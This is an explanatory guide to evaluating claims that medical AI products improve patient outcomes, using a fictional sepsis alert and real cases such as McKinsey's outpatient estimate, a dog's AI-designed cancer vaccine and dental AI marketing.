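# How to check public claims that AI improves health outcomes

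## What these claims say and what would count as evidence for them

Hospitals and clinics use artificial intelligence (AI) to read scans, write up consultations and monitor patients' records for signs of trouble. The companies that sell these products, and some public officials, often say the products save lives, prevent errors or will cure diseases. An outcome claim is a statement that patients live longer, suffer less or function better because of a product. Some outcome claims rest on published trials. Others are unsourced, meaning the speaker gives no study, dataset or method that an outsider can inspect.

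Suppose a company sells hospitals a program that scans patients' records and warns staff when someone may be developing sepsis. Its chief executive announces, "Our sepsis alert cut deaths by 20%." The figure is based on the death rate among patients recorded as having sepsis, which fell from 15% to 12% after the alert came into use.

Sepsis is a life-threatening condition in which the body's extreme response to an infection damages its own organs. The World Health Organization's *Sepsis* (2024) cites an estimate of 11 million sepsis-related deaths, a fifth of all deaths worldwide, and notes that treatment works best when it starts early. The claim that a program could save lives by spotting sepsis sooner is therefore plausible, but Oxman, Chalmers and Dahlgren (2022), in *Key Concepts for Informed Health Choices*, warn against assuming that a plausible explanation is enough.

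Which patients are "recorded as having sepsis" depends partly on the definition a hospital applies. According to *The Japanese Clinical Practice Guidelines for Management of Sepsis and Septic Shock*, a 1992 definition counted a body-wide inflammatory response to infection as sepsis, while the 2016 definition requires life-threatening organ dysfunction.

### Five kinds of statement

People who talk about a product like this one easily run together five kinds of statement, and each needs different evidence.

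| Kind | The same alert, in one sentence | What a checker would need |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | "The alert flags 80 of every 100 patients who have sepsis." | Alarms set against confirmed diagnoses |
| Process | "Patients with sepsis now get antibiotics 40 minutes sooner." | Treatment times with and without the alert |
| Business result | "The alert saves a typical hospital $1 million a year." | Accounts, including the cost of the alert |
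| Patient-centred outcome | "Fewer patients with sepsis die because of the alert." | Deaths with and without the alert, in comparable patients |
| Prediction | "In ten years the alert will have made sepsis deaths rare." | The reasoning and assumptions, since no results exist yet |

Any of these claims can be true while the others are false. An alert can flag most patients with sepsis without changing anyone's treatment, and a hospital can save money without improving patients' outcomes.

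A patient-centred outcome is a result that patients themselves experience, such as death, stroke, readmission, symptoms or quality of life. The *BEST (Biomarkers, EndpointS, and other Tools) Resource* (2016), a US government glossary from the FDA-NIH Biomarker Working Group, defines a clinical outcome in almost the same way, as one that reflects how a person "feels, functions or survives". Accuracy is instead a surrogate endpoint, a measurement that people use in place of a patient-centred outcome.

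Surrogates can be credible evidence. Blood pressure is a surrogate that doctors track because high pressure raises the risk of stroke and heart attack. Regulators approve some treatments on a surrogate alone, once strong clinical data show that changing it predicts a specific benefit. For the sepsis alert, someone would first have to show that better detection reliably leads to fewer deaths, which is most of what the chief executive is claiming.

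Process measures describe how staff deliver care. *Types of Health Care Quality Measures*, from the US Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality (AHRQ), gives the share of people who receive mammograms as an example, and contrasts it with an outcome measure such as the death rate after surgery. Some measures, such as length of hospital stay, can be hard to classify. A shorter stay may mean that the patient recovered faster or that the hospital discharged the patient to free the bed, and a finance director might count it as a business result. *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes* (Abulibdeh, Cajas Ordóñez and colleagues, 2026), which classifies the trials behind AI devices, counts length of stay as a process measure unless the trial tied it directly to clinical events.

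### Six levels of efficacy

Radiologists met this problem decades before AI, when new scanners produced better pictures and nobody knew whether patients gained. Fryback and Thornbury set out a six-level model for judging diagnostic tests in *The efficacy of diagnostic imaging* (1991). They wrote about images, but the levels fit an alert well enough:

1. **Technical quality.** The program receives the right data and gives the same score for the same patient each time.
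2. **Diagnostic accuracy.** Its alarms match the patients who really have sepsis.
3. **Diagnostic thinking.** An alarm changes what the doctor believes is wrong.
4. **Treatment.** The changed belief changes what the doctor does, for instance by bringing antibiotics forward.
5. **Patient outcome.** The changed treatment means that fewer patients die or suffer lasting harm.
6. **Benefit for society.** The health gained justifies the money and staff time spent.

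Success at each level is necessary for success at the next, but not sufficient. Suppose 100 patients have sepsis and the alert flags 80 of them. Doctors had already suspected sepsis in 60 of the 80. Staff start treatment sooner for 12 of the other 20, which saves one life, because the other 11 would have lived or died regardless. An alert that catches 80% of cases has then saved one patient in 100. The hospital must weigh that one life against the harm from false alarms, such as needless antibiotics and attention drawn away from other patients.

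The dependence between levels also helps in checking a claim. If deaths fell but patients did not receive treatment any sooner, the alert probably did not cause the fall.

Where early treatment is known to save lives, a more accurate test should help if the extra cases it finds are ones that doctors would otherwise have missed and can usefully treat. Developers can fairly argue that counting deaths for every new version of their software would be slow and expensive. Lung cancer screening supports their case, since large trials have shown that low-dose CT scans of people at high risk reduce deaths. But developers are still assuming that the extra cases their software finds meet both conditions, and *Diagnostic Excellence, Imaging Stewardship, and Re-establishing the Value Proposition in Radiology*, a 2026 review, concludes that assumptions of this kind often fail.

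Even in lung screening, researchers have hardly tested whether AI improves patient outcomes. *Commercial AI for CT lung cancer screening* (Antonissen, Schalekamp and colleagues, 2026) reviewed the peer-reviewed evidence on 16 products sold in Europe and found 60 studies. Forty-two measured diagnostic accuracy and 15 measured the effect on radiologists' judgement. One examined treatment decisions, and none examined patient outcomes or costs to society. Six of the products had no peer-reviewed studies.

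A claim at a high level can still come from a weak study. The invented sepsis claim is at level five because it concerns deaths, but it rests on a simple comparison of two periods. A good result in one place also doesn't show that a product will work elsewhere. *Radiology AI Deployment and Assessment Rubric (RADAR)*, a later adaptation of the model for AI, adds a seventh level for whether a product works in the particular hospital considering it.

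### The basic numbers

Suppose a hospital admits 1,000 patients, of whom 50 have sepsis, and the alert sorts them as follows.

| | Sepsis | No sepsis | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alarm | 40 | 95 | 135 |
| No alarm | 10 | 855 | 865 |
| Total | 50 | 950 | 1,000 |

**Sensitivity** is the share of patients with the condition whom the test flags, here 40 of 50, or 80%. **Specificity** is the share of patients without the condition whom the test does not flag, here 855 of 950, or 90%. The two can differ widely in the same test. In Altman and Bland's *Diagnostic tests 1* (1994), a liver scan has a sensitivity of 90% and a specificity of 63%.

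Neither number tells a nurse how far to trust an alarm. For that she needs the **positive predictive value**, the share of alarms that are correct. Here it is 40 of 135, or 30%, so seven alarms in ten are false. It depends heavily on how common the condition is, as the formula in Altman and Bland's *Diagnostic tests 2* (1994) makes plain:

positive predictive value = (sensitivity × prevalence) ÷ [(sensitivity × prevalence) + (1 − specificity) × (1 − prevalence)]

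Prevalence is the share of patients who have the condition, which is 5% in this hospital. If it were 2%, the same alert would raise 16 correct alarms and 98 false ones per 1,000 patients, and its positive predictive value would drop to 14%. In Altman and Bland's liver scan example, positive predictive value also falls with prevalence, from 88% where three-quarters of patients have liver disease to 45% where a quarter do.

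Many alerts calculate a risk score first, and someone then chooses the score at which the alarm sounds. **AUROC** (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) describes the scores and does not depend on that choice. It is the chance that a random patient with the condition scores higher than a random patient without it, where 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect. Suppose two patients with sepsis score 0.9 and 0.4, and three without it score 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. Pairing each patient with sepsis with each patient without it gives six pairs. The patient with sepsis scores higher in five of them, so the AUROC is 5/6, or about 0.83.

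AUROC depends only on how a model ranks patients by risk, so it can stay high even when the predicted risks would mislead a doctor. Van Calster, Collins and colleagues (2024) point out in *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions* that dividing every predicted risk by 100 would not change the AUROC, although a patient with a 90% risk would then appear to have a 0.9% risk. They conclude that no AUROC value is high enough to label a model useful.

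The chief executive's 20% is a **relative change**. Deaths fell from 15% to 12% of recorded patients, and that drop of 3 percentage points is 20% of the starting level. The **absolute change** is the 3 points, or 3 fewer deaths per 100 recorded patients. If deaths had fallen from 1.5% to 1.2%, the relative change would still be 20%, but the absolute change would be 3 fewer deaths per 1,000. Both figures are correct, but Oxman and colleagues cite a systematic review of randomised trials in which people judged effects to be larger, and found them more persuasive, when they were given in relative terms. They advise readers never to base a decision on a relative effect alone.

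This arithmetic doesn't show whether the alert caused the fall in deaths. AHRQ notes that outcomes result from numerous factors, many of them outside care providers' control. A **control group** helps separate the product's effect from those other factors. It consists of similar patients who do not get the product and receive something else, often usual care, which is called the comparator. If deaths at a similar hospital without the alert fell from 15% to 13% over the same period, 2 of the 3 percentage points probably had some other cause. The invented claim has no control group, so it describes a before-and-after study.

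In a **randomised trial**, chance decides who gets the product, so the groups tend to be alike, even in ways nobody has thought to measure. For example, researchers could toss a coin for each of 4,000 patients with a suspected infection, and run the alert for 2,000 of them. If 300 patients die without the alert and 240 die with it, the death rates are 15% and 12%, the same as in the chief executive's claim. The trial would be far stronger evidence, because both groups received care in the same hospital over the same months.

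### Who has to prove what

The burden of proof lies with the company, because it chose to make the claim and should know which records the 20% came from. An outsider who doubts the figure cannot prove that no supporting study exists. Medicine treats new therapies the same way. *Absence of evidence is not evidence of absence* (Altman and Bland, 1995) says it is usually reasonable not to accept a new treatment without positive evidence in its favour.

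An unsourced claim is unproven, but it may still be true. Oxman and colleagues write that claims without fair comparisons behind them are "not necessarily wrong" but give people too little basis for belief, and that such claims often turn out to be wrong. Abulibdeh and colleagues found patient-centred results for only 3 of 1,357 AI devices on the US market, so treating missing evidence as disproof would mean dismissing nearly all of them.

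Some of those devices may well work. Researchers once ran 24 trials of clot-dissolving drugs, mostly streptokinase, in people who had just had a heart attack. Only five showed a statistically significant benefit, meaning one that chance alone would rarely produce. The pooled results of all 24 showed that the drugs cut deaths by 22%, and Altman and Bland blame the weak individual trials for doctors' long delay in recognising this.

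They also limit the rule when the question is about possible harm to the public. A lack of evidence that something is dangerous may be a poor reason to do nothing about it. If nurses report that false alarms from the sepsis alert are pulling them away from sick patients, the hospital should look into it without waiting for a trial.

A critic who says that the alert saves nobody also needs evidence. A small study that finds no difference is rarely enough. Altman and Bland describe a trial of two treatments for bleeding veins that enrolled 100 patients, although the researchers had calculated that they needed 1,800. The trial had a 5% chance of detecting a worthwhile difference if one existed. The researchers declared the treatments equally effective, even though their data were compatible with a gap of up to 20 percentage points in cure rates. A hospital that tried the sepsis alert on 100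 patients and saw no drop in deaths would likewise have learned very little about whether the alert saves lives.

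## Restating a claim and tracing it to its source

The first two steps in checking a claim are to restate it so that its testable parts are clear, and then to trace it to whoever collected the evidence. Neither step requires statistics. Restating comes first because a checker can't tell whether a source supports a claim without knowing what the claim is.

### Rewriting the claim

A complete outcome claim has six parts: the patients, the product and its version, the comparator, the outcome, the size of the effect and the period. The table shows what the fictional company has disclosed about each part of its claim, "Our sepsis alert cut deaths by 20%".

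| Part | Disclosed | Missing |
|---|---|---|
| Population | Patients recorded as having sepsis | Which hospitals, how many patients, which definition of sepsis |
| Product and version | "Our sepsis alert" | The version, and the risk score at which the alarm sounded |
| Comparator | Patients treated before the alert came into use | What else changed between the two periods |
| Outcome | Death | Whether this means death in hospital or within a fixed time, such as 30 days |
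| Size of effect | A fall from 15% to 12% | The number of deaths in each period |
| Period | "Before" and "after" | The dates, and the length of each period |

The rewritten claim is: "At [hospitals not named], 15% of patients recorded as having sepsis died during [dates not given], before [version not given] of the alert came into use, and 12% died during [dates not given], after it came into use." It leaves out the word "cut" because that implies the alert caused the fall in the death rate.

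Each gap in the claim could change its meaning. Suppose the hospitals recorded 1,000 patients with sepsis before the alert, and 150 of them died. The alert then prompts staff to also record sepsis in 250 patients with mild illness who would have survived anyway. If the number of deaths stays at 150, the death rate falls from 15% to 12% (150 of 1,250). The company can report this as a 20% fall even though the alert has saved nobody.

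If a claim leaves out details, a checker should leave them blank rather than fill in the most likely guess. If the wording has several possible meanings, it helps to write out each one, since they may need different evidence. The checker should also record the original wording, the speaker, the date and the occasion.

### Following the claim back

A claim may pass through several kinds of document before it reaches the public. Each can answer some questions and leaves others open.

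| Source | What a reader can learn from it | What remains open |
|---|---|---|
| News story | Who made the claim, when, and how others replied | Whether the reporter looked at the evidence or only at a press release |
| Press release | The wording the organisation chose, and often the name of a study | Whether the study supports that wording |
| White paper, a report that a company publishes itself | The company's data and methods, if it discloses them | Whether outside experts would accept them |
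| Customer story | That a named hospital uses the product, and what its staff think of it | How the product did at hospitals the company chose not to feature |
| Preprint, a paper posted before peer review | The methods and results in full | Whether reviewers will find errors or ask for changes |
| Trial registration | What the researchers planned to measure, in whom, and when they filed the plan | What they found, unless they have added results |
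| Journal paper | The methods and results after review, usually with the funding and the authors' interests | Whether the result holds in other hospitals or for the version now on sale |

The order is only a rough guide to reliability. A white paper that reports full patient counts can be more useful than a journal paper with a vague methods section. Peer reviewers also rarely see the raw data.

A reader can trace a claim by checking whether each document names an earlier source. If one doesn't, searching for the exact figure and a few distinctive words often finds older uses of the figure, and the oldest is the best lead. The search can stop at a document in which someone explains how they collected and counted the data. If it leads only to an unsupported statement by the company, the claim is unsourced.

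Ten news stories that repeat one press release count as one source. Customer stories also need care, because the company selects them. A checker can ask the hospital in the story whether its own analysts produced the figure or the company supplied it.

### Comparing a press release with its paper

The quickest method is to put the release and the paper side by side and find the release's main number in the paper's results. The checker then compares each part of the rewritten claim with the paper. The release may describe a different group of patients, or present a secondary result as the main one. Verbs are especially worth checking, because a paper might report that deaths "were lower after" a hospital introduced an alert, while the release says that the alert "saves lives".

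For *The association between exaggeration in health related science news and academic press releases* (2014), Sumner, Vivian-Griffiths and colleagues measured how often press releases and news stories exaggerate health-related research. They compared 462 releases that 20 leading UK universities issued in 2011 with the original papers and with 668 news stories about the research.

| Kind of exaggeration | Share of releases | Share of news stories, when the release exaggerated | Share of news stories, when it did not |
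|---|---|---|---|
| Stronger advice to readers than in the paper | 40% | 58% | 17% |
| Stronger claim of cause and effect | 33% | 81% | 18% |
| Applying animal results to people | 36% | 86% | 10% |

The study was observational, so it doesn't prove that the releases caused the exaggeration in the news. Some journalists may have overstated the findings on their own. The study covered universities, not companies, so the rate of exaggeration in AI companies' releases could be higher or lower. But it gives a good reason not to count a news story and the release behind it as two separate confirmations.

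A paper's abstract can mislead too. In *Misrepresentation of Randomized Controlled Trials in Press Releases and News Coverage* (2012), Yavchitz, Boutron and colleagues checked 70 press releases about randomised trials for "spin", meaning wording that makes a treatment look more beneficial than the results justify. They found it in 47% of the releases and in the conclusions of 40% of the papers' abstracts. Releases were much more likely to contain spin if the abstract did. A checker who compares a release only with the abstract could therefore find that they match and still miss the spin, so the comparison should use the results section and its tables.

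### Earlier wordings and questions for the company

Companies revise their web pages, and an older version may contain a source, a footnote or a more modest number. The Internet Archive's Wayback Machine stores dated copies of many pages. A checker enters the page's address, opens the oldest copy that contains the claim, and moves forward until the wording changes. The dates of the copies just before and after the change show roughly when it happened. The archive misses many pages, so it's worth saving a copy of the current page before contacting the company. Preprint servers usually keep every version of a paper, so changes between drafts are easy to find.

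A page's source code can also contain other wordings of its headline. Landi (2026) covered a speech on medical AI for the trade outlet Fierce Healthcare. In the article's browser title, a politician "throws fuel on" a debate. The social media headline is about a "physician backlash", and in the web address, doctors "push back". These differences don't show which wording came first, but they give a checker more phrases to search for. Many news pages also record when an editor last changed them.

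If the trail stops at the company, the next step is to ask. For the sepsis alert, useful questions would be:

1. Which study or dataset does the 20% come from, and can you send it?
2. How many patients and how many deaths were there in each period, and what were the dates?
3. Which hospitals does the figure cover, and did you leave out any that used the alert?
4. How did those hospitals define sepsis, and did the definition or the way staff recorded it change?
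5. Which version of the alert did they use, and is it the one you sell now?
6. What else did the hospitals change at the same time, such as staffing or treatment rules?
7. Who did the analysis, who paid for it, and did anyone write down the plan before seeing the results?

If a company answers the second question, outsiders have enough information to redo the calculation. If it replies that the data are confidential, that may be true, since hospitals do restrict the use of patients' records, but the claim remains unproven because outsiders can't inspect the evidence. The claim also remains unproven if the company doesn't reply, and a fair write-up includes when the checker asked and how long the company had to respond.

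### "Better informed than any doctor in the country"

On 29 September 2026, Robert F. Kennedy Jr., the US health secretary, spoke at a summit of his "Make America Healthy Again" movement. Landi quoted him as saying that AI can give patients a second opinion "much better informed than any doctor in the country".

A longer quotation changes what AI seems to be compared with. Defend Public Health's *Whopper of the Week* (2026), an opinion piece by an advocacy group critical of Kennedy, includes the preceding sentences, in which Kennedy describes a patient with a thousand-page medical record and a six-minute appointment with a doctor who has no time to read it. The group's quotation has an ellipsis just before the sentence about second opinions, so anyone who needs the exact words would need to check the recording of the summit, which the piece links to.

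The sentence has at least four possible meanings:

- **AI takes in more of a patient's record than a doctor can in six minutes.** The comparator is a rushed doctor. Researchers could test this by counting the important facts that each one misses or gets wrong.
- **AI has more medical knowledge than any doctor.** The comparator is every doctor in the country, including specialists in the patient's disease. Exam scores would be relevant, but they are a surrogate.
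- **AI's second opinions are more often correct than a doctor's.** This is a claim about accuracy, and a test would need to use real patients with confirmed diagnoses.
- **Patients who get a second opinion from AI end up healthier.** Only this is an outcome claim, and it needs a control group.

The six-minute example best fits the first meaning, which is plausible. "Any doctor in the country" is a much stronger claim. The passage doesn't name a product or a study.

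Some evidence supports the claim about accuracy. Perrone (2026) writes in the Associated Press report *RFK Jr.'s embrace of AI confounds some MAHA allies and medical experts* that several recent studies found AI working alone did better on critical decisions than doctors, even those who had AI help. Those studies generally gave the AI detailed written cases, much like those in a medical exam. When researchers watched patients use chatbots in real time, the patients often left out information the AI needed for a correct diagnosis, and the chatbots often mixed good advice with bad. A patient seeking a second opinion at home is in a situation closer to the one in the real-time studies, though an AI with access to the full medical record might have some of the information patients leave out.

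The experts in Perrone's report were mostly answering Kennedy's broader argument that AI would free Americans from "medical tyranny" by letting them fact-check medical advice. Zeke Emanuel, a cancer specialist and bioethicist at the University of Pennsylvania, replied that AI draws on the medical literature and case studies, so it gives patients medical expertise. Robert Wachter of the University of California, San Francisco, agreed with Kennedy that AI will give patients more insight into their health, but expected it to reinforce mainstream medical recommendations more than the contrarian views Kennedy often favours.

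Emily Hilliard, a spokesperson for Kennedy's department, said Emanuel was describing "one narrow use" of AI. She said Kennedy wants people to use AI to understand their health data, compare the data with the evidence and make better decisions with their doctors. She also made a process claim, that AI will help doctors work faster and give them more time for patients. Her reply doesn't support the comparison with "any doctor in the country". The doctors' replies don't refute it either, because they are about whose views AI will spread, not how often AI is right.

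According to Defend Public Health, Kennedy also quoted Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, as saying that it should be malpractice for a doctor to diagnose or prescribe without at least checking AI. Readers of the piece get that remark third-hand, and Altman is the person to ask for evidence. Perrone reports that OpenAI was among the summit's sponsors, who paid up to $300,000 each. The sponsorship is a reason to ask for evidence, but it doesn't make the remark false.

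The group's own piece also needs checking. According to its headline, Kennedy wants people to see a chatbot and "not your doctor", but the words the piece quotes are about a second opinion. The piece also cites a 2026 survey in which more than 70% of doctors called the accuracy and reliability of AI's output a hurdle to clinical use. The survey measured doctors' opinions, so it can't show how often AI makes mistakes.

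### McKinsey's 16% to 22%

The summary of Landi's article also mentions a report that the consulting firm McKinsey issued that week. In Landi's wording, McKinsey asserts that AI "already can perform" 16% to 22% of US outpatient care (care without a hospital stay).

The report is *The AI-powered future of care*. An article in the Dominican newspaper El Día, *IA proyecta cambios en modelo de atención con impacto en RD* (2026), describes the same figure more narrowly. The article says that 16% to 22% of outpatient insurance claims, the bills sent to insurers, correspond to components of care AI could potentially perform. Those services make up 13% to 19% of outpatient spending, and the newspaper warns that this share is not an estimate of savings.

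"Already can perform" suggests that AI is ready to do the work now, while "could potentially" leaves open what would have to happen first. A share of bills is also different from a share of care, because a brief check-up and a complicated procedure may each count as one bill. The spending figures suggest that these services are somewhat cheaper than average. If the two low estimates go together and the two high estimates go together, the services' average cost is between 81% (13 ÷ 16) and 86% (19 ÷ 22) of the average for all outpatient bills.

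A reader should check the report's methods for how anyone decided what AI could do, because the percentages don't show this. The judgement might come from doctors, McKinsey's consultants or a computer model that sorted billing codes, and each would deserve a different degree of trust. It also matters whether "perform" means working alone or with a doctor approving each decision, and whether any existing product has done the task safely with real patients. A reader should also check why the estimate runs from 16% to 22%, since the range could reflect uncertainty about today's technology or two different scenarios.

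In the six-part template, the 16% to 22% figure has a population (US outpatient bills) and a size, but no named product and no patient outcome. It estimates how much work AI might do, so it can't on its own support the statement in McKinsey's *Insights on Healthcare*, the firm's list of its publications, that AI "can improve quality". That statement is part of a one-line summary that begins "AI won't replace clinicians", which readers could easily miss if the figure circulated alone.

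El Día's article also reports that AI could perform a substantial part of the core tasks in occupations that employ 11 million of the 19 million US health workers. People repeating this could easily shorten it to "AI could replace 11 million health workers", which would be wrong because workers may still have plenty to do even if AI performs a substantial part of their tasks.

### Rosie's cancer vaccine

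Paul Conyngham, an Australian AI consultant, had a dog named Rosie with incurable mast cell cancer. He pursued a personalised mRNA vaccine, which carries genetic instructions meant to train the immune system to attack a particular tumour. He used ChatGPT, the chatbot Grok and AlphaFold, a program that predicts the shapes of proteins. He also used genome sequencing and had help from researchers. Altman and Kevin Weil, OpenAI's vice president of science, publicised the story, and Weil called it a glimpse of personalised medicine accelerated by AI.

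Developments Today's *A feel-good AI story ran ahead of the evidence* gives this account, but it is a rewrite of an article by the news site The Decoder, so the two count as one report. The next sources to check would be the executives' own posts, Conyngham's published description of his method and Rosie's veterinary records.

The implied claim is that an AI-designed vaccine treated the cancer of a dog named Rosie. Developments Today reports that Rosie improved, but it gives no tumour measurements and says there is no evidence the vaccine made any difference. Rosie was also receiving a PD-1 inhibitor, an approved type of drug that helps immune cells attack tumours, so even a precise measurement of a shrinking tumour wouldn't show which treatment was responsible.

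Better records could narrow down the possible explanations. If dated scans showed that the tumour began to shrink before Rosie received the vaccine, the vaccine couldn't explain the start of the improvement. Blood tests might show whether her immune cells responded to the vaccine's targets. A response would make an effect more believable, but it would still be a surrogate for a health outcome.

A single case can be convincing when the patient would otherwise certainly have declined, the recovery is fast and large, and there was only one treatment. Rosie had more than one treatment, so her case does not meet the last condition. It can show that someone with technical skills and expert help could pursue a personalised treatment using AI, and that alone may interest researchers. To learn whether such vaccines work, researchers would need to treat a group of dogs and compare them with similar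 dogs that received only the PD-1 inhibitor. Conyngham has made his method public, so others can examine or repeat it.

Egan Peltan, a critic quoted by The Decoder, argued that the PD-1 inhibitor was the most likely explanation for any improvement. That is a reasonable inference, because these drugs have a strong record as cancer treatments and the vaccine has none, but that record doesn't prove what the drug did in this dog. Conyngham says a chatbot first pointed him towards PD-1. If so, AI may have helped Rosie even if the vaccine did nothing.

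### A critic's figure

Critics of AI in health care also repeat numbers from weak sources. In June 2026 the National Academy of Medicine published *The Opportunity Cost of Market Narratives in Health Care AI*, a commentary by Estiri, a medical AI researcher. Estiri warns that health institutions are unprepared for a fall in the AI market. The evidence includes a claim that the share of companies abandoning most of their AI projects rose from 17% in 2024 to 42% in 2025.

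The reference for those figures is a guide to getting a return on AI spending, published by Axis Intelligence, a marketing site. The same two percentages appear in a survey that S&P Global Market Intelligence, a business research firm, reported in early 2025, which is almost certainly their original source. The firm surveyed more than 1,000 people at companies in North America and Europe. The 42% is the share whose companies had abandoned most of their AI initiatives before putting them into full use.

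The 42% figure is real, but it covers businesses in general, not hospitals in particular. Estiri introduces it as evidence about the overall market, then argues from separate investment figures that health care "appears to be following a similar trajectory". Neither Estiri nor the survey supports quoting the 42% as a failure rate for medical AI.

The survey also counts companies, not projects. A company that tried three projects and dropped two counts the same as one that dropped 90 out of 100. Companies drop projects for many reasons, including cost, and a hospital that stops a weak pilot early may be protecting its patients. The 42% is a business result, so it can't show whether the projects companies kept improved anyone's health.

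## What companies gain from a health claim and what the law requires of them

After tracing a claim to its source, a checker should ask who gains if people believe it. The answer can help explain why evidence is missing and suggest which documents to ask for, though it can't show whether the claim is true. The law can also suggest what to ask for, because a company must usually have evidence for a health benefit before advertising it.

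### Why a claim can come before the evidence

Suppose the company behind the sepsis alert has enough money to last 18 months. It could spend it on getting the alert cleared for sale, on finding customers, or on a randomised trial to test whether the alert reduces deaths. Almost everyone the company deals with gives it a reason to put off the trial.

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) usually doesn't require a trial. Most AI devices in the US reach the market through 510(k) clearance, in which the FDA accepts that a device is substantially equivalent to one already sold. In *Lowering the Cost of Healthcare*, written testimony to a US congressional committee, Obermeyer (2025) says that getting an AI product through FDA review costs nearly $1 million and takes months or even years. A company that has paid for this review has little money left for a trial.

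Trials can be expensive. *SPIRIT 2025 explanation and elaboration*, a guide to writing trial protocols, cites a median of $21.4 million for an industry-funded phase 3 trial, the large final test that a new drug usually goes through. The average for trials funded by Britain's National Institute for Health and Care Research was about £1.3 million. A software trial could cost even less if a hospital's record system assigned patients to groups and counted the deaths. But as Abulibdeh and colleagues point out, researchers must fit the product into the daily work of several hospitals, connect it to different record systems and train the staff. By the time they finish, the company may have replaced the version they tested.

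Investors don't insist on a trial either. Abulibdeh and colleagues argue that investors value young companies far more for milestones such as clearance than for evidence that patients benefit. Later, investors want growth. Estiri's commentary for the National Academy of Medicine describes the "Series B" funding round as the point at which a start-up has to show it can expand beyond pilot projects. Digital health companies completed 30 such rounds in the first nine months of 2025, on pace for about 40 that year, down from more than 60 a year over the previous four years. A company competing for scarce money needs customers quickly, and a claim such as "cut deaths by 20%" can help it win them.

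According to Abulibdeh and colleagues, insurers cover cleared devices whether or not anyone has shown that the devices improve outcomes. Obermeyer says developers hold back from clinical AI because they can't predict what insurers will pay. Both can be right, since some products have a settled price and others don't, but in both cases the company doesn't earn more when more patients survive.

A successful trial could still pay for itself if hospitals preferred products with good evidence, but they would have to be able to tell good evidence from bad. Estiri warns that a hospital unable to check a vendor's claims on its own patients ends up depending on the vendor's promises. Jessica Morley of Yale, a speaker at a British conference, told Digital Health News that NHS trusts are under enormous pressure to adopt AI, but that "nobody really knows how to evaluate" whether it is the right solution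 (*Experts caution against 'snake oil' claims in AI research*, 2026). If buyers can't tell a tested alert from an untested one, a company that pays for a trial has higher costs than its rivals and gains little in return. If the trial finds no benefit, the company also loses its best marketing claim.

Abulibdeh and colleagues present this account as an interpretation. They found registered trials for only 34 of 1,357 devices, which is consistent with it, but they didn't measure how much each incentive matters. They also didn't compare these devices with ones that don't use AI, so the shortage of trials may be common to medical devices in general. Some companies may have unpublished studies. The incentives make it unsurprising that a company lacks evidence, but they don't show that it knows its product doesn't work.

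### Paying for AI that works

As a remedy, Obermeyer suggests that the biggest buyer, the Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), change what it pays for. CMS, which runs the main US public insurance programmes, could create payment codes for AI that achieves a particular goal. The codes would be open to any vendor, with a price based on the value the AI creates.

Obermeyer's main example is sudden cardiac death, which kills more than 300,000 Americans a year. A defibrillator implanted in the chest can stop the fatal heart rhythm, but doctors often can't tell who needs one. As a result, many people die without a defibrillator, while two-thirds of implanted devices never fire. Each device costs up to $50,000. Obermeyer's team trained an AI system to predict the risk from an electrocardiogram, a tracing of the heart's electrical activity. If the system directs defibrillators to the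 right patients, it could save lives and money, and a payer could reasonably give some of the savings to the system's maker.

The difficulty is deciding what counts as value. Obermeyer suggests that CMS and the FDA set evidence standards such as "a certain level of predictive performance against a given outcome", which is a standard of accuracy. In a footnote, he says that it takes a randomised trial to learn how an AI tool affects patients' health in practice. If CMS paid only for accurate prediction, companies would have little more reason than they have now to find out whether patients live longer. CMS could instead pay a modest price for accuracy and a higher one after a successful trial.

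Obermeyer also has a stake in the answer, as he discloses, because he co-founded Dandelion Health, which holds a large set of patient data and is working with the American Heart Association to evaluate AI for heart disease. In his testimony, he recommends that the FDA either build its own capacity for such evaluations or work with professional societies, and he cites Dandelion's project as an example. His proposals deserve consideration on their merits, but his company might benefit from them.

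In his testimony, he also made a claim about outcomes, telling the committee that by the end of "this session" hundreds of Americans would have suffered sudden cardiac deaths "preventable with AI". At 300,000 deaths a year, about 34 people die this way every hour, or about 100 in a three-hour hearing, including those whose deaths nothing could have prevented. If he meant a session of Congress, which lasts for months, the number could easily reach hundreds. But by his own account his team was only starting to test the system in practice, so nobody yet knew how many deaths it would prevent.

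### How money changes the wording

Advertisers write about revenue when buyers care about it. In *Selling Sickness or Helping Patients in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*, Moezzi and Hofmann (2026) examined how four companies market AI that reads dental X-rays. They collected material from websites, social media and press releases in September and October 2025. Much of it promised dentists higher "case acceptance", meaning that more patients agree to the treatment their dentist proposes.

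| Company | Wording about business | Wording about patients or care |
|---|---|---|
| Pearl | "Boost Case Acceptance with AI" | "objective, chairside evidence" |
| Overjet | "18× average ROI" (return on investment) | "improve oral health outcomes" |
| VideaHealth | "unlock hidden revenue" | a "second set of eyes" that catches problems earlier |
| Diagnocat | Lower costs and smoother work for the practice | Accurate diagnoses, with the dentist making the final decision |

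Only Overjet's "improve oral health outcomes" is an outcome claim. VideaHealth's "second set of eyes" is a claim about accuracy.

The most precise numbers are about sales. Pearl advertised increases in acceptance of 37% for scaling and root planing (deep cleaning below the gum line), 34% for crowns and 19% for fillings. Suppose a dentist recommends crowns to 100 patients and 50 accept. If the 34% is a relative increase, 67 would accept with the AI. The 17 extra patients are better off if their teeth would otherwise have broken, but if the dentist could safely have left the teeth alone, they have paid for a procedure that removes healthy tooth. The advertised figure would be the same in either case.

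Pearl also told dentists, in some of its material, that AI images make it "harder for patients to question" a treatment plan. A clear picture can help a reluctant patient understand a real problem, and Moezzi and Hofmann accept that AI can be used to promote appropriate treatment. They object to marketing that treats a patient's doubts as an obstacle to a sale. In the material they reviewed from four companies, they found no mention of the risk of unnecessary treatment.

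The study can't show how common this kind of marketing is, because the researchers chose prominent companies and selected material on topics such as patient communication, case acceptance and revenue, leaving out purely technical pages. They also didn't measure whether dentists who bought the software treated more patients unnecessarily. But the examples show why a checker should look up what a company's percentage measures. Another Overjet figure, "25% higher care acceptance", could easily become "25% better care" after a few retellings.

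### Studies that the maker paid for

Sponsorship can affect the research as well as the advertising. The largest body of evidence comes from drugs and conventional devices. Cochrane's *Industry sponsorship and research outcome*, a 2017 review by Lundh and colleagues, combined 75 papers that compared company-sponsored studies with others. Sponsored studies were 1.27 times as likely to report that the product worked and 1.34 times as likely to reach a favourable overall conclusion. If 50 of every 100 other studies found a benefit, about 64 of every 100 sponsored studies would find one.

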